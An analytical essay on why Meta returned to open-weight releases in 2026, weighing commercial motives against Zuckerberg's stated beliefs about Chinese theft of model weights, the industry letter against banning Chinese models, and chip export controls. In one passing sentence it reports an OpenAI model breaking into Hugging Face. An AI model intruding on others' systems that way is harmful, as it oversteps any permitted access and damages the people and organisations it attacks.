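European law explains less of Meta's return to open releases than some reports suggest. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, presents the release as taking advantage of the AI Act's exemptions for open-source models. Muse Spark Open almost certainly doesn't qualify, because its licence requires larger companies to ask for permission and so isn't free and open-source in the Act's sense. Glimmer has a better chance, because its licence qualifies and, by the usual estimate, a model of its size reaches the Act's threshold for systemic risk only after training on about 56 trillion tokens. Even if Glimmer is exempt, Meta would avoid only some paperwork.

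Politics in Washington seems to have mattered more. Meta released Glimmer during what Fortune (2026) called a coordinated media blitz, which included a July opinion piece by Zuckerberg in The Wall Street Journal, an essay in August and interviews with selected outlets. He was asking the government to make things easier for American open models. That request would have sounded odd if all of Meta's current models had been closed, and Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters, was an inexpensive open model he could point to.

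Meta's leaders had also promised open models on the day they closed Muse Spark, and they kept the promise within about four months. They had not specified a date, size or level of ability, so Meta could keep the promise without giving up anything it was selling.

Zuckerberg's remarks make the policy less clear. In September, he said on the podcast Sources that it was "extremely dangerous" for competitors to train more advanced models without making them public, according to Sina's *Meta首席AI官汪滔：不会开源最强模型，但会继续发布优秀开源模型* (2026). The article contrasts this with Wang's statement five weeks later that Meta doesn't usually open its top models. Zuckerberg may have meant models that a laboratory uses internally and offers to nobody, in which case Meta can object to them and still sell Wonder with its weights closed. If he meant closed weights, his warning also applied to what Meta was about to do.

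### China in Meta's explanations

Neither Zuckerberg nor Wang cited Chinese theft or the PLA's use of Llama as a reason for closing Meta's models. In July 2025 Zuckerberg talked about safety, size and competitors. Wang spoke of biological risk in June 2026 and gave two general reasons in October. Kitson reports these as "security and performance", and "security" could suggest theft. Sina's account uses a Chinese word that can mean either safety or security, followed by one for capability. Both reports are second-hand, and "safety" is the more likely meaning given what Wang had said in June.

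The dates also make it less likely that the PLA's use of Llama led Meta to close its best models. Meta released Llama 3.3 a month after the ChatBIT story and Llama 4 four months after that, both with open weights. If the story had changed Meta's policy, the company would have had good reason to withhold those weights.

Meta's leaders also did not treat Chinese use as a problem when they returned to open weights. Kitson, drawing on Bloomberg, reports that Wang expects developers in China to use Muse Spark Open and regards foreign adoption as a good thing, so long as the centre of open-source development is in the United States. The only link to China in the accounts of the closure is CNBC's report about DeepSeek, where the worry was about a competitor building on Meta's published work.

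Meta takes some account of theft in general. Its safety report on Muse Spark has a section on how it secures the model's weights, and closing a model would make little commercial sense if Meta expected competitors to have a stolen copy within weeks.

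## Do Meta's claims about China follow its interests?

Almost everything Meta's leaders have said about China and AI since 2024 has been part of an argument about American rules. One simple explanation is that Meta plays down the danger of Chinese access because giving models away is good for business. Another is that Zuckerberg believes what he says and would say the same if Llama had been a commercial mistake.

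Most of Meta's statements can't separate the two, because both explanations predict them. Suppose a company that cares only about profit would oppose limits on open models 95% of the time, and a sincere believer in openness 90% of the time. Someone who first thought the explanations equally likely and then heard Meta oppose such a limit should put the commercial one at

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%.

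A reader who considers the two explanations equally likely would become 75% confident in one of them after seeing evidence three times as likely under that explanation. Such evidence has to come from cases where Meta's interests changed or conflicted with its stated beliefs.

| Situation | If profit drives the claims | If Meta believes them |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's business changes | The claims change with it | The claims stay the same |
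| A restriction would hurt Meta's competitors | Meta supports it | Meta opposes it if it reduces access |
| A principle would cost Meta something | Meta applies it only to others | Meta accepts the cost |

Both explanations can also be partly true. People find it easy to believe what benefits them financially, and Zuckerberg could sincerely believe an argument that he would have checked more carefully if accepting it had cost Meta money.

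### The industry letter of July 2026

After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, reports circulated that the Trump administration might stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations responded with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Meta signed it, as did Microsoft, Palantir, IBM, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation.

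Zuckerberg's 2024 letter was about whether American weights would reach China, whereas this one was about whether Americans could keep using Chinese weights, though it does not mention China by name. The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since the developer loses control of them and altered versions are hard to trace. They answered that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that closed models "can be breached". The point about breaches is the closest the letter comes to Zuckerberg's argument about espionage, but it is much weaker than claiming that closing a model achieves nothing.

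An incident that month supported the point about defenders. Reuters reported that when an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face had to use a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself because closed models restrict cybersecurity work.

Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, noted that the three biggest names missing from the letter were OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the companies with most to gain from a crackdown. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI later signed. Microsoft's updated copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), listed more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including Amazon and SpaceX but not Anthropic.

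Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, argued that everyone who opposed a ban had a business reason to. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models. Replit, which builds its programming service on other companies' models, wants cheap ones. OpenAI may have feared a government that decides which models companies can offer. Forlini may be right about all of them, but motives are easy to find afterwards. OpenAI was absent on Friday but signed a few days later, and its interests could apparently explain both decisions.

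Meta's signature is more informative because a ban would clearly have helped the company. Meta was about to release its own open models, and their main competitors were Chinese. If American companies had lost access to Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, Muse Spark Open would probably have been the best open-weight model they could use that October. A company that only wanted customers for its models might not have signed.

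Meta also had commercial reasons to oppose the ban. It had reportedly used Alibaba's Qwen to help train its own models, and a law against one country's open weights could make it easier to restrict everyone's. On balance, Meta's signature is modest evidence of its sincerity.

### Zuckerberg's summer campaign

Zuckerberg then made the case himself in a Wall Street Journal article of 28 July, *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (2026), writing that the defining question was who would have access to "superintelligence", AI that surpasses human ability. He thought broad access would help defend against cyberattacks but wanted governments and other institutions to coordinate on biological risks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026).

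At about the same time, the Financial Times published an interview with Mark Zuckerberg headlined *Mark Zuckerberg says US should not ban Chinese AI* (Murphy, 2026). He said a ban would not be "an effective solution" and that American companies should find and remove whatever was holding them back, according to AsiaOne's *Meta's Zuckerberg warns against curbs on Chinese AI models* (2026). In a separate interview with The Wall Street Journal, quoted by Quartz, he complained that a government review of 30 or 60 days was "quite a meaningful amount of time" in such a fast-moving field.

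On 10 August, the day Meta released Muse Glimmer, Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. Its policy passages, which Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026) quotes at length, combine a warning about Chinese competition with a list of requests. He wrote that foreign laboratories have an advantage because American ones face more restrictions on training data, and that Washington should reduce these restrictions. He again opposed limits on foreign open models, which he said would give people worse AI and centralise it. He also wanted the government to leave distillation alone.

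All of these requests would help Meta. Authors have sued it over its training data, and it planned to spend up to $145 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. It also trails the best AI laboratories and could learn from their models' outputs. PPC Land counted 16 uses of "open source" in the essay and no mentions of advertising, which brings in nearly all of Meta's revenue.

Distillation is a fair test of whether Meta follows its own principles when they work against its interests. Zuckerberg defended the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Two months later, Meta extended the licence conditions for Muse Spark Open to the model's outputs. It had released Glimmer without such conditions, but Glimmer is a small model. Meta seems to care more about being free to learn from other companies' best models than about letting those companies learn from its own.

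Bloomberg, Reuters and Axios do not mention the 2024 espionage argument in their accounts of the essay. Zuckerberg told Axios that he worried more about centralisation than about any of the specific risks other people discuss. By then Meta was selling access to closed models, so it had less use for an argument that closing them was futile. The argument's absence fits the commercial explanation, though Zuckerberg may have been answering a different question.

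Mike Masnick, who wrote the Techdirt article, agreed with nearly all of the policy passage but distrusted its author. He suggested that Zuckerberg became concerned about concentrated power just as Meta was losing the AI race. But Zuckerberg was already warning about a handful of closed AI companies in April 2024, when Llama was close to the frontier.

That August, Reuters reported, citing two sources, that the administration had told developers it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests. This gave companies another reason to publish their weights, since they could avoid waiting 30 days for a review.

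### Chips and copied files

Zuckerberg wrote in the essay that American chip export controls "have been successful for slowing the progress of foreign labs" and should continue, according to The Star's *Five takeaways from Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI*. That sounds odd given his earlier argument that America couldn't keep AI from China.

Zuckerberg seems to have been talking about American AI when he told Bloomberg that a lockdown would be "really wrong". His reason was that the United States thrives on open and decentralised innovation, which has little to do with selling chips abroad. The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg opposes locking China down on AI technology* (2024) makes his change of position look like a complete reversal because it reports the remark as being about China. He had also credited the controls with some effect before the essay, telling Patel in April 2025 that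 they had forced DeepSeek to spend its effort on getting more out of limited hardware.

It is also consistent to think that a government can control chips better than files. A thief could carry the finished Llama 3.1 405B model on a pocket-sized drive, but Meta trained it on about 16,000 H100 chips. A server with eight of them weighs roughly 130 kilograms, so a smuggler would have to move about 2,000 servers, or 260 tonnes of equipment, to match what Meta used.

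Partial success also means something different in the two cases. If customs officers stop four smuggled chips in five, China gets a fifth of the computing power it tried to buy. If a company stops four attempted thefts in five, and five independent attempts take place, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%,

and the thief can copy the stolen file as often as he likes. Leaky chip controls still do most of their job, while leaky security may fail completely.

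The essay undermines the 2024 argument in another way. Zuckerberg praised the controls for slowing foreign laboratories, although some chips still get through. He also warned that any policy delaying American releases "even by a month" could put American leadership at significant risk. If a month matters that much, so do the several months a Chinese developer would need to steal a model or build its own when an American company keeps its weights closed. In 2024 he gave that delay no value, so he seems to weigh delays that American policy causes Meta more heavily than delays that closed weights would have caused China.

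His praise for chip controls is weak evidence of his motives. Meta buys chips and doesn't sell them, so the controls cost it nothing and may leave more chips for it to buy. Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the July letter, loses sales because of the controls.

### Earlier warnings about Chinese theft

Zuckerberg's belief that China steals American technology predates Llama. In July 2020, a member of a House subcommittee asked the heads of Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google whether the Chinese government did so. Zuckerberg said it was "well documented". Apple's Tim Cook and Google's Sundar Pichai said they had no first-hand knowledge of theft from their own companies, though Pichai later corrected himself about a 2009 attack on Google.

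Llama didn't exist in 2020, so the business case for releasing it can't explain that answer. But Facebook had another reason to bring up China. TikTok, owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, was taking young users from Instagram, and Facebook was warning Congress that weakening American technology companies would help Chinese ones. Still, Zuckerberg didn't invent the premise of the 2024 argument to defend Llama.

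Before he joined Meta, Alexandr Wang warned about China more insistently than Zuckerberg did. In written testimony to a House committee on 9 April 2025, Wang (2025) said that export controls had helped preserve the American lead in computing "for the time being", but that Chinese chips were closing the gap. He also described seven new Chinese bases for data annotation, the labelling of examples from which models learn. Scale AI, the company he then ran, sold annotation services and had the US military as a customer, so alarm about China was good for its business.

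On the podcast of Shawn Ryan, a former Navy SEAL, Wang accused China of large-scale espionage against American technology. Zero Hedge's *'Open Secret'* presented this as a warning from Zuckerberg's new AI chief. Shortform's *#208 Alexandr Wang* dates the episode to 12 June 2025, as Meta was concluding its investment in Scale, so Wang presumably recorded it while he was still Scale's chief executive.

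Wang shared Zuckerberg's premise about theft but not his conclusion. According to ChinaTalk's *Scale's Alex Wang on the US-China AI Race*, he had discussed ways to prevent AI espionage without crippling innovation or profiling immigrants. Looking for such methods would make little sense if theft were bound to succeed.

At Meta, Wang gave biological risk as the main reason for the closed models, and in October 2026 he welcomed the prospect of developers in China using Muse Spark Open. He could fear the theft of Meta's best model and not mind Chinese use of an older one without contradicting himself. But his public emphasis changed when he left a company that profited from alarm about China for one that wanted users everywhere.

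### Advertising money from China

Meta has a larger financial interest in China than in Llama. The Chinese government has blocked Facebook since 2009, but Chinese companies such as Temu and Shein pay Meta to reach customers abroad. Meta's *Form 10-K* (2025), its annual report for 2024, lists $18.35 billion in revenue from China, about 11% of the total. At the company's overall operating margin of 42%, the profit would be about $7.7 billion, well above the $1 billion to $5 billion a year that openness saved in the earlier illustration. Meta's table of 2025 revenue by region does not list China separately, but reports $53.8 billion for all of Asia-Pacific.

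This income matters to Meta. In December 2025, Reuters reported Meta's estimate that 19% of its Chinese advertising revenue came from scams, illegal gambling and other banned content. According to internal documents, a special team halved the share in 2024 and then had to pause its work after Zuckerberg became involved. Meta said the team had always been temporary.

Zuckerberg has repeatedly offended Beijing, though, which a company anxious to protect $18 billion in sales would try to avoid. He accused China of espionage, praised the chip controls and allowed American forces to use Llama. Fear of losing Chinese advertisers could help explain why he opposed a ban on Chinese models, but it is a poor explanation for his claims about theft.

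### Sarah Wynn-Williams's testimony

On the day Wang testified in the House, Sarah Wynn-Williams, a director of global public policy at Facebook until 2017, testified before a Senate subcommittee. Its chair, Josh Hawley, was one of the two senators who had written to Zuckerberg about the LLaMA leak. Wynn-Williams said under oath that Facebook's executives had repeatedly undermined American national security to win favour in Beijing. Meta called her testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims", and said that its past interest in entering China was public knowledge and that it doesn't operate its services there today.

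| What Wynn-Williams alleged | What other evidence shows |
|---|---|
| Facebook built censorship tools for the Chinese market | The New York Times reported on such a tool in 2016. Facebook never launched its service in China |
| From 2015 Facebook briefed Chinese officials on AI and other technologies, to help China outcompete American companies | The claim about purpose rests mainly on her account, and Meta rejects her testimony |
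| A "straight line" leads from those briefings to the Chinese military's use of Llama | The researchers built on models that Meta released from 2023, six years after she left |
| Llama contributed significantly to DeepSeek | DeepSeek acknowledged that its early models largely followed Llama's design |
| Meta built an $18 billion business in China | The annual report confirms the amount, which comes from advertisers and not from Chinese users |

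The "straight line" claim is the weakest of these. Chinese researchers did not need the 2015 briefing to download Llama in 2023, and no public evidence connects the two. Wynn-Williams also had a personal interest, since she had just published a memoir about Facebook and was in a legal dispute with Meta over promoting it.

Facebook courted the Chinese government for years and prepared to censor posts in return for entry. In October 2019, Zuckerberg told an audience at Georgetown University that the company had never reached an agreement with China on operating there, and presented Chinese internet companies as a threat to free expression. His public view of China hardened once he no longer expected Facebook to be let in. He may have learned something from the negotiations, but a company following its interests would also have changed its tone at about that time.

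The record fits a mixture of the two explanations better than either alone. Zuckerberg has said for years, under different commercial conditions, that China steals technology. But when he raises the point and what he concludes from it have depended a good deal on what Meta wanted from the US government.

### Agreement from people without Meta's stake

Anyone who attributes Meta's claims purely to commercial interest also has to explain why people who gain nothing from Meta agree with much of what it says. Fortune (2026) reported that Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, called Zuckerberg "annoyingly out of touch on his best day" but thought he was right about the importance of open-source AI. Masnick had defended open models for some time before the essay. William Hannas, who works at a university research centre, said he didn't see how anyone could keep China out. The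 Biden administration's export officials left open weights uncontrolled because they thought the benefits outweighed the risks.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had an opposing interest. In a post Anthropic published on 27 July, he wrote that barring American businesses from using Chinese open models would shield American AI companies from competition and do nothing about his main security concerns. He suggested that the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to the PLA and the security services. He also supported chip controls, so he and Zuckerberg agreed on two of the main questions of that summer.

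This agreement gives Meta only limited support. Lane and Masnick support openness and Amodei opposes a particular ban, but those positions don't commit them to the view that theft makes secrecy pointless. Amodei wanted the government to crack down on large-scale distillation, which would be wasted effort if China were certain to get the same capabilities anyway. Yusuf Mahmood, who put China about seven months behind, likewise treated theft as a problem to solve, and told the House committee on China to view Chinese companies' successes in the context of a state-backed campaign of theft.

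Developers of closed models have commercial reasons to stress the dangers. Free models take customers from Anthropic and OpenAI, and a crackdown on distillation would protect what they sell. Amodei also wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model. Such tests might be sensible, but they would burden a company that publishes weights more, because it can't add safeguards to copies people have already downloaded. Anyone who dismisses Zuckerberg's claims because of his interests would have to dismiss Amodei's too, and would still not know how easy weights are to steal.

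Meta's commercial stake is a good reason to check its claims, but it can't make them false. Zuckerberg's remark about thumb drives was true regardless of what Meta stood to gain, and RAND, which has no model to sell, agreed that no company could count on stopping a determined state. His conclusion that closing models denies China nothing is wrong, whatever Meta's motive, because closing them could still delay China's access.

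A company's motive matters more when outsiders can't check its claims. Meta knows much better than outsiders how well it guards its model weights and how often anyone has tried to steal them. Zuckerberg gave no figures for either when he argued that theft was easy, and because that argument favoured his business, his word alone is weak evidence about both.
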